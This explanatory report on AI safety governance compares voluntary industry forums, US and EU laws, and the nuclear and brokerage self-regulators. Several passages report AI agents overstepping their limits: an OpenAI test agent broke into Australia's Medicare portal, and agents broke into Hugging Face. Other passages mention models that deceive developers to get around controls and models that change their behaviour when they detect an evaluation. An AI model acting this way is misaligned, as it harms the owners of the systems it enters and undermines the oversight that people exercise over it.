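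An independent reader could also count how many redactions remove alarming evidence and how many remove reassuring evidence. Suppose a draft contains 20 alarming and 20 reassuring pieces of evidence, and the company removes ten. If its reasons had nothing to do with how alarming the evidence was, about five of the ten would be alarming. The chance that nine or more would be is only about 1 in 240, so that result would be good reason for suspicion.

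Leaving alarming evidence out of a safety report would not prove that the report had been softened, because the most alarming evidence may also be the most secret. Someone who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk. For example, a technique that makes AI research much faster would both worry a safety researcher and interest a competitor.

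A more direct test would be to give one group of experts the full report and another group the public version, and ask both how serious the risk is. If the second group consistently thought it less serious, the edits softened the report, whether or not the company intended that. The experts would have to promise confidentiality, and the company would have to trust them. Comparing the first and final drafts would be a simpler way to find changes in tone and emphasis. Companies would find either test uncomfortable, but neither would require them to publish confidential information.

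### A tobacco case with an archive

The cigarette industry is an older case in which outsiders eventually saw the internal documents. In December 1953, after experiments and surveys had linked smoking to cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The following month they launched the Tobacco Industry Research Committee through an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into smoking and health with advice from scientists who had no interest in the industry. They renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

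The Council funded a good deal of real science, and many of its grants went to respected universities. In the early 1970s it supported Freddy Homburger, a Massachusetts researcher who was exposing hamsters to cigarette smoke. Some of the animals developed cancer of the larynx. Homburger later testified that the Council had replaced his grant with a contract so that it could control publication. Its representatives then asked him to describe the growths as a noncancerous change in the tissue, and warned that he would get no more money if he refused. He said he compromised on "microinvasive" cancer, a milder description than he had intended.

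Homburger also planned a press conference about the results. In an internal memo, the Council's publicist described getting it cancelled and added that the recipients would probably not want to keep the memo.

Protecting trade secrets can't explain these requests, because the findings about hamsters' larynxes contained none. Concern for accuracy is a slightly better defence, since pathologists can disagree about where abnormal growth ends and early cancer begins. But correcting the description didn't require threatening Homburger's funding or stopping him from speaking to journalists. The testimony and the memo together make the innocent explanation very hard to believe, though the published paper alone would have given readers little reason for suspicion.

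The public learned about this mainly through lawsuits, years after the paper appeared. Court cases and settlements in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, and that the Council had been part of the scheme. According to Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*, the California working group behind a draft report on frontier AI believes that outside risk assessments could have given decision-makers the evidence that the tobacco and energy industries kept from them.

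The comparison with AI has limits. The cigarette companies denied a danger that their own scientists recognised, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warn about the dangers of their products and have published some very unflattering findings. The Council could threaten Homburger's income, while METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates. But the Council's contractual control over publication resembles Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports. In both cases the company or industry body can object to a word, and the researcher needs its cooperation to continue.

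The Council was also a joint industry body, so it resembles a voluntary safety forum more closely than any of the recent AI cases do. The evidence on AI concerns reports about companies that each invited evaluators in separately, or reports that a company wrote about itself. Even METR's report on four companies was METR's own work, and the companies did not have to agree on the text.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a safety report being softened inside the Frontier Model Forum. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, because the Forum does not publish its drafts or its members' comments on them. It could keep both and let an independent reader compare them with the final reports after a year or two, when most of the technical details would have lost their commercial value.

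## How do forums compare with binding laws and state-led reports?

OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, must obey California's law on frontier AI and has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It also reviewed a draft of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its findings about a dangerous model could therefore reach others in four ways, each with its own rules about who may read or change them.

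The Californian and European laws are binding regimes, which place legal duties on companies and set penalties for breaking them. The *International AI Safety Report* is a state-led report. Governments commissioned it to assess risks, and it binds no one. The table compares three binding regimes with the Frontier Model Forum, an example of a forum that only companies can join.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | Company-only forum |
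|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Active since 2023 |
| Who writes | Each developer, about itself | Each developer, about itself | Each developer, about itself | Staff and member companies |
| Who can veto | Nobody, but the developer may redact on listed grounds | Nobody, but the developer may redact | Nobody, but the developer may shorten the public version | Members, who control the board |
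| What companies must disclose | Safety framework, risk summaries, critical incidents | Safety framework, transparency reports, critical incidents | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | Nothing |
| By when | Incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has happened | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No published deadline |
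| To whom | The public and the state's emergency office | The public and a new state office | The European AI Office | Other members |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None published |
| What the public sees | Frameworks, model reports and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | Frameworks, model reports and a yearly report by the new office | Summaries, where the code considers them necessary | Briefs and general updates |

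Under all four arrangements, most information about companies' models comes from the companies themselves, since they run the tests and hold the data. The laws differ from the forum mainly in the consequences a company can face for reporting nothing or making a false report.

### California makes companies keep their own promises

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

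A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The law does not prescribe what those approaches should be, so a company could probably satisfy the requirement about evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them.

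California can therefore fine a company for breaking its own published promise, which the Forum cannot do. But this gives companies a reason to promise less. In 2025, before the law took effect, xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks without clearly justifying the changes. A large developer can still weaken its framework under the law, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any important change.

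When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, but a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

Companies can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, which nobody outside the Forum can do with its reports. But no independent person has to check the redactions before publication.

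*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind this design. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own precautions and lets the state check what they report, which is meant to produce evidence for later laws.

### Which incidents California hears about

SB 53 requires developers to report only very serious events. They must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either leads to death or injury. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Finally, they must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows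 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Only this last category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so most near misses fall outside the law. This is close to the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation, in its May 2026 brief, that voluntary channels handle near misses. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that OpenAI asked in August for an amendment to make the law cover more, including incidents during training and evaluation.

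The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. Large developers must also send the Office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months by default. From 1 January 2027, the Office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

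By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public record of an incident report under SB 53. This is very weak evidence that companies filed none, because the law would have kept any report secret. If the first yearly summary lists no incidents, readers still will not know whether nothing happened, the definition excluded what happened, or a company failed to report.

The law also gives the state a second source of information by letting employees who assess or manage risks report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. Their employer may not punish them for it. This protection also covers reports to federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not reports to outside evaluators. It would therefore be of limited use to people like the two who believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with evaluators.

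### Small fines and an older law

SB 53 was stricter before it passed. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

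A fine of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue. If a developer expected California to catch half of all violations, the fine would deter only those worth less than $500,000 to it. A year's membership of the Forum seems to cost about that much. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably worry companies more than the fine.

California has started to use its wider powers against OpenAI over the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena, served on 1 October, demanding information about cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. A forum can ask a member for the same information but cannot require an answer, as a state can.

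California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

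The Associated Press reports that the lawsuit claims public nuisance and deception, and does not mention SB 53. These older laws may serve the state better, because having to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million and the attack may not have met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The court has not yet ruled on whether the older laws apply, but the lawsuit shows that an AI company can be sued under laws that were not written for AI.

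### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is closely modelled on SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought the two laws closer together (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The main difference in incident reporting is the deadline, which will be 72 hours in New York and is usually 15 days in California. KPMG gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to file a report under the act.

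CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among American states on requiring published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. Three federal bills from late 2026, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, were still proposals in early December, so they imposed no duties.

A federal law could stop California from receiving incident reports directly, even if the law did not mention SB 53. California may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, and the federal rule would not have to require reports to the state. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it.

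### Europe's code is voluntary, but the duties are not

The EU's AI Act is stricter with general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 with comments from companies, academics and campaigners.

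Companies choose whether to sign the code. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, while a company that refuses has the same legal duties and must prove by other means that it meets them. A company can escape a forum's rules by leaving, but withdrawing from the code does not remove its duty to satisfy the European Commission.

The Commission published the code's first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused to sign in July, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum therefore did not perfectly predict which companies would accept the code's safety rules, since Meta belongs to the Forum and xAI does not.

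The code is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Signatories must generally have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signatories must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15.

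The European Commission's AI Office receives the full framework and model reports. Companies publish summaries only if these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive material. In principle, the European regulator sees more than California's emergency office does, but the public is entitled to see more under California's law.

The possible penalties are also much larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which California cannot do under SB 53. But it is too early to judge the Act by its fines, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 and its investigations usually take far longer than four months.

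### Ninety-seven days in Australia

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament to give an unusually detailed account of what happened next.

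OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get private data from another health agency, it found a way to run its instructions on the Medicare server. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers considered the damage relatively minor.

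OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. When asked why it had waited, OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The email went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, and called both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable.

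OpenAI took 54 of those 97 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell Australia. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later, and the public five days after that. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident could have shortened only the 29 days between OpenAI recording the breach and telling Australia. The next table applies each set of rules to the breach, as if OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August.

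| Rules | Would they have covered the breach? | Deadline | Who would have received the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a dangerous way | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Not in force, and would probably have excluded it too | 15 August | New York's new office |
| EU code | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | The European AI Office |
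| Company-only forum | Only if OpenAI chose to share it | None | Up to five competitors |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Each sends the report to the authority or group that made the rule, but the server's owner had the most urgent need to know. A simple improvement would be to require companies to notify the owner of any outside system that their models enter without permission, even if no one is harmed. No public account shows whether OpenAI told other members of the Forum.

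The 54 days before discovery are harder to shorten by law. A deadline that starts with discovery may even reward a company for not looking for breaches. OpenAI found the breach through its own review, which brought it a great deal of trouble. A law could require companies to monitor their agents and keep records, so that failing to notice a breach would be a violation.

Rost argues that disclosure works well when secrecy is the only obstacle, as with a simple statistical tool that any trained reviewer could check. But recent frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so even full access may not reveal what they would do outside the evaluation. Rost offers this as a hypothesis based on six cases. The Medicare breach fits it only partly, since OpenAI could reconstruct what the agent did once the company searched its records.

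### What Australia plans to require

The government ordered a rapid review by several agencies. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a mandatory regime for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use;
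- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish a safety framework;
- adapt to updated standards and rules.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government has not yet said how large the penalties would be, which companies the law would cover, what would count as an incident or what "rapidly" means. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so Australia's rules, like the American bills, are not yet binding.

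The review also recommended considering a new crime of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the crime would apply to a company whose model behaves harmfully if the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia's federal police had not opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime to them.

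Australia may also try to combine a duty to report with the candour that the Forum hopes to get from confidentiality. The review recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A parliamentary committee went further in its final report, described in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Under its proposal, regulators could not penalise a company on the basis of information it was required to give certain authorities about a possible unauthorised activity. They could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on their own evidence.

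This resembles the protection that American pilots get for reporting their mistakes. It should make companies less afraid to report early, but it could complicate enforcement, because a company might argue that investigators would never have found their evidence without its report. The law would need a clear test for what counts as independent evidence.

The government has published the review's recommendations but not the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. The public cannot check what is missing, as with the evaluators' reports that Anthropic and OpenAI redacted. The emails about the breach became public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

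### Who can change the International AI Safety Report

At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments agreed to commission the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and AI pioneer, chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February.

More than 30 people wrote the report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and three groups then reviewed a combined draft: a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. They had "full discretion" over the content, and the nominated panel gave only technical feedback.

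The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so nearly all of the Forum's members could object to the draft, but they could not remove anything. If a company disliked a passage about models evading control, it had to persuade the writers that the passage was wrong.

The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or the governments that supported it, which makes this arrangement easier to accept. Since none of them has to endorse every sentence, they don't need a veto to protect their reputations. A forum's report, by contrast, usually represents its members' views, so they will naturally want to approve it.

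This freedom lets the writers state disagreement and uncertainty openly. For example, they consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

The international report summarises existing research, and its writers have no power to demand unpublished evidence. If a company removes the most informative evidence from an evaluator's report, the international report probably lacks it too. It also makes no specific policy recommendations, which may help keep the governments' support but leaves readers to decide what to do.

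Governments could still put indirect pressure on the project. The British government's AI Security Institute provides part of its secretariat, and a government that dislikes the results can withdraw its support. China nominated a member of the panel, but the United States, where most leading developers are based, is not listed among the nominating countries.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The February edition appeared before OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare website and Hugging Face, so its discussion of agents escaping their developers' control relied on earlier evidence. The team had published two shorter updates in autumn 2025 to reduce this problem, but yearly reports and occasional updates cannot replace timely warnings.

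### A summary that governments approve line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more power over its text. Scientists write its long assessment reports, and governments accept these without editing each sentence. But each report also has a short Summary for Policymakers, the part most officials read. Government delegates meet for about a week to approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report.

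The summary survives this procedure because many of the 195 member governments' delegations agree with one another, and those that object usually bargain over a sentence's wording instead of blocking it. The scientists can also point to the evidence in the full report. If each government had even a 1% chance of blocking a given sentence, independently of the others, only about one sentence in seven would survive.

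*A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and three colleagues, compared successive versions of recent summaries. It found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53%, but shortened politically sensitive passages on which governments could not reach consensus.

A longer text is not necessarily a stronger one, since delegates can add either useful explanations or qualifications that make a risk look less certain. But the pattern suggests that approval by consensus weakens a text most on the most politically contentious subjects. In Berlin in 2014, governments discussed a section on international cooperation that the American economist Robert Stavins had helped write. Stavins later said they had deleted almost 75% of it, including nearly all the explanations and examples, because that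 was the only version every government in the room would accept.

Readers could still find the missing material in the full report, which governments had not edited in this way. The IPCC also publishes its drafts and reviewers' comments after finishing a report, so outsiders can study what changed. A similar archive for the *International AI Safety Report* would let outsiders see whether comments from companies or governments had weakened it.

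Scientists can also soften a report without pressure from governments. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear exaggerating more than understating. In 2007, for instance, the IPCC's main projections of sea-level rise left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists did not yet understand well enough to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report*'s writers have full discretion, but their own caution can still lead them to soften it.

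### Different readers need different reports

After the Medicare breach, no single report could have served every reader well. Australia needed to know that an agent had entered its server. Other developers needed to know how the agent got in, so they could check whether their own models would do the same. Citizens and legislators needed some idea of how common such incidents are and what experts think they mean.

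A forum is best at warning other developers without informing attackers. A regulator would take longer to build the same trust with every company's security staff. But forum members share only what they choose to.

Binding law is better than a voluntary forum at obtaining facts that a company would rather withhold or disclose late. It can set a deadline, punish a false statement and protect an employee who reports a violation. Most of the weakening of these laws happens before any company writes a report, when legislators narrow the definition of an incident or reduce a fine. Even if every report under SB 53 were honest, the reports might still omit the Medicare breach. Companies can then redact more from the public versions.

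State-led reports explain what experts dispute better than forums or binding laws do, as long as neither companies nor governments can remove a finding. They come too late to help in emergencies and depend on what others have disclosed. It is often easier to study how their findings were softened than how a forum's were, because the IPCC, unlike the Frontier Model Forum, publishes its drafts.

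## When has an industry body gained real power over its members?

Industry bodies have sometimes gained real power over their members, usually with help from the state. Two American examples are the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects nuclear plants, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokers. INPO relies on peer pressure, insurance and a strict regulator, while FINRA can fine a firm or bar a broker from the industry. The companies planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modeled it on FINRA, but it lacks the legal backing that gives FINRA its power.

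### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The Ohio operators noticed in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

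After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year, and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Another accident could have turned the public against all of them, and Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO refers to this shared risk in its title, *Hostages of Each Other*. Federal law also makes each operator contribute to the damages from a serious accident at anyone's plant, up to a maximum that is now well over $100 million per reactor.

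INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years, including managers and engineers on loan from other utilities. They watch the staff for about two weeks, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public never sees the grades, but Rees describes closed meetings where INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how each company had done.

The American chemical industry's association also ranked its members privately, and some reportedly resigned under the pressure to improve. A nuclear operator would find it much harder to leave INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, requires operators to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident. A utility that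 quit INPO would therefore have to find another insurer for a very unusual risk or endanger its licence.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best test of what INPO can do alone. INPO criticised the plant's management for years in the 1980s without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that its managers were still not dealing with the causes, and the chief executive and the president left in early 1988. INPO's detailed knowledge of the plant made its criticism hard to dismiss, but the board acted only when the NRC was keeping the plant closed.

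American reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. Around 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have generated by running constantly at full power, and by the early 2000s they produced about 90%. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they could in the chemical industry.

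In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The damage had built up over years, but neither INPO's teams of expert peers nor the NRC's inspectors had found it. The operator later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million.

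Outsiders have little chance of noticing what INPO misses. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep INPO's reports on safety incidents from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. The court feared that INPO would otherwise stop sharing such reports. The ruling protects the candour that the Frontier Model Forum also values, but it means that people living near a plant must trust the NRC to read the reports well.

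### Brokers cannot quit FINRA

FINRA grew out of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which brokers could originally choose whether to join. In 1938 Congress let brokers form associations to police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and NASD registered with the SEC the following year. NASD members could give one another trade discounts, but its rules made them charge non-members the same prices as the general public, so a broker that stayed out lost a good deal of business.

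In 1983, Congress required nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). FINRA replaced it in 2007, when NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed the exchange's members. FINRA now oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individual brokers.

FINRA's staff can demand a firm's records and question its employees. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, or bar an individual from working for any member. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million plus interest, partly for giving millions of them false or misleading information. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records in a free online database, so customers can see the kind of information that INPO keeps confidential.

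A broker that loses its FINRA membership usually loses its whole business, which is far more than a company loses by being outside an ordinary forum. In the example of the six companies, membership brought benefits worth 4, which was too little to make any of them adopt a practice that left it 7 worse off.

The SEC supervises FINRA closely. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, inspects its work, and hears appeals from firms and brokers, who can then go to court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. American courts may therefore refuse to let a private body put a company out of business unless a public authority reviews its decision.

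### Missed frauds and lenient discipline

NASD and FINRA missed major frauds despite their legal powers. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that staff had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 about the financier Allen Stanford, who was selling investors fraudulent certificates of deposit. The staff did not pursue the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were within their authority. Stanford's fraud, which collapsed in 2009, cost investors billions of dollars. Bernard Madoff, who ran an even larger fraud, had held senior positions at NASD. The SEC also missed chances to catch him.

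NASD also failed to stop its members from keeping prices high. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares on the Nasdaq market, which NASD ran. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, which the dealers earned, at 25 cents or more. The SEC censured NASD in 1996 for failing to police the dealers, and NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. The Justice Department separately sued 24 dealers for breaking competition law and settled with them.

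FINRA can be lenient with individuals too. Egan, Matvos and Seru studied American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Brokers can also ask arbitrators to erase customers' complaints from the public database. Honigsberg and Jacob found that brokers who succeeded were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the erasures removed some of the warnings that customers most needed.

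### What gives these bodies power

INPO and FINRA have three advantages that most voluntary forums lack. Exclusion would damage a member's business, because a nuclear operator needs insurance and a broker needs permission to trade. People from outside each company check what it does. And both bodies have the backing of a state that can close a plant or a firm.

An industry body seems to need outside inspection, members who can't easily leave, and a regulator that acts on its findings. Certification gave Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, an outside check, but companies could still leave and no regulator acted on the auditors' findings. Studies found no discernible effect on pollution or accidents. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had outside inspectors at the Peach Bottom plant but still had to wait for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to act. The National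 Association of Securities Dealers is a partial counterexample, since it had real influence before membership became compulsory, but federal law allowed the members-only discounts that made it expensive to stay out.

INPO also had an advantage that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most of its members were local monopolies, and state regulators generally let them pass reasonable costs on to customers, so a utility that spent more on training did not lose business to the utility in the next state. AI developers compete for the same customers, engineers and investors, so a costly precaution can help a rival. In this they resemble brokers more than nuclear operators, so the law behind FINRA is especially relevant to them.

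### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The Straits Times quotes him as saying the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need expensive computing power and highly paid specialists. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic.

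Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered one and drafted an executive order, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The order stalled after Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan adds that it lacked support inside the administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections.

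The working group has discussed four main functions:

- supporting tests of models by outsiders before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- defining what companies must do to fulfil the safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

The last two would fill gaps in AI governance. Many of the companies' promises are too vague for anyone to prove that a company broke them, and an auditor cannot do much to check a promise that has no agreed meaning. Accreditation could also stop a company from hiring a friendly but unqualified auditor, as long as the companies do not control who gets accredited.

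The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Industry insiders doubt that the centre has enough expertise and money to keep up, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A well-funded Authority could test more thoroughly, but its funders would be paying it to find faults in their own products.

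Membership was also undecided. 李 reports that the Authority would set the threshold at which a model needs evaluation. Meta and many developers of openly available models were not expected to be in the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how the Authority would make them take part. The founders also had not explained what it could do to a member that failed a test or hid an incident. Without the power to act against such members, the Authority would resemble FINRA in name and structure but could do little more to a careless company than the Frontier Model Forum can.

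The choice of leaders could give the body some independence. The people under discussion to lead it included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who led President Biden's science office, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advises the federal testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some of these people had not yet been approached. Respected leaders could resign in public protest if the companies ignored them, but an independent board majority, which Hassabis proposed, would protect the body's independence better.

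The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, none of the three appears to have announced that the Authority has started work, and a claim that they announced a joint body in October lacks first-hand confirmation, so the Authority is best treated as a plan.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has dates attached to it but creates no organisation. Executives signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026: Sundar Pichai for Google's parent company Alphabet, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Huang for Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that President Trump signed it too.

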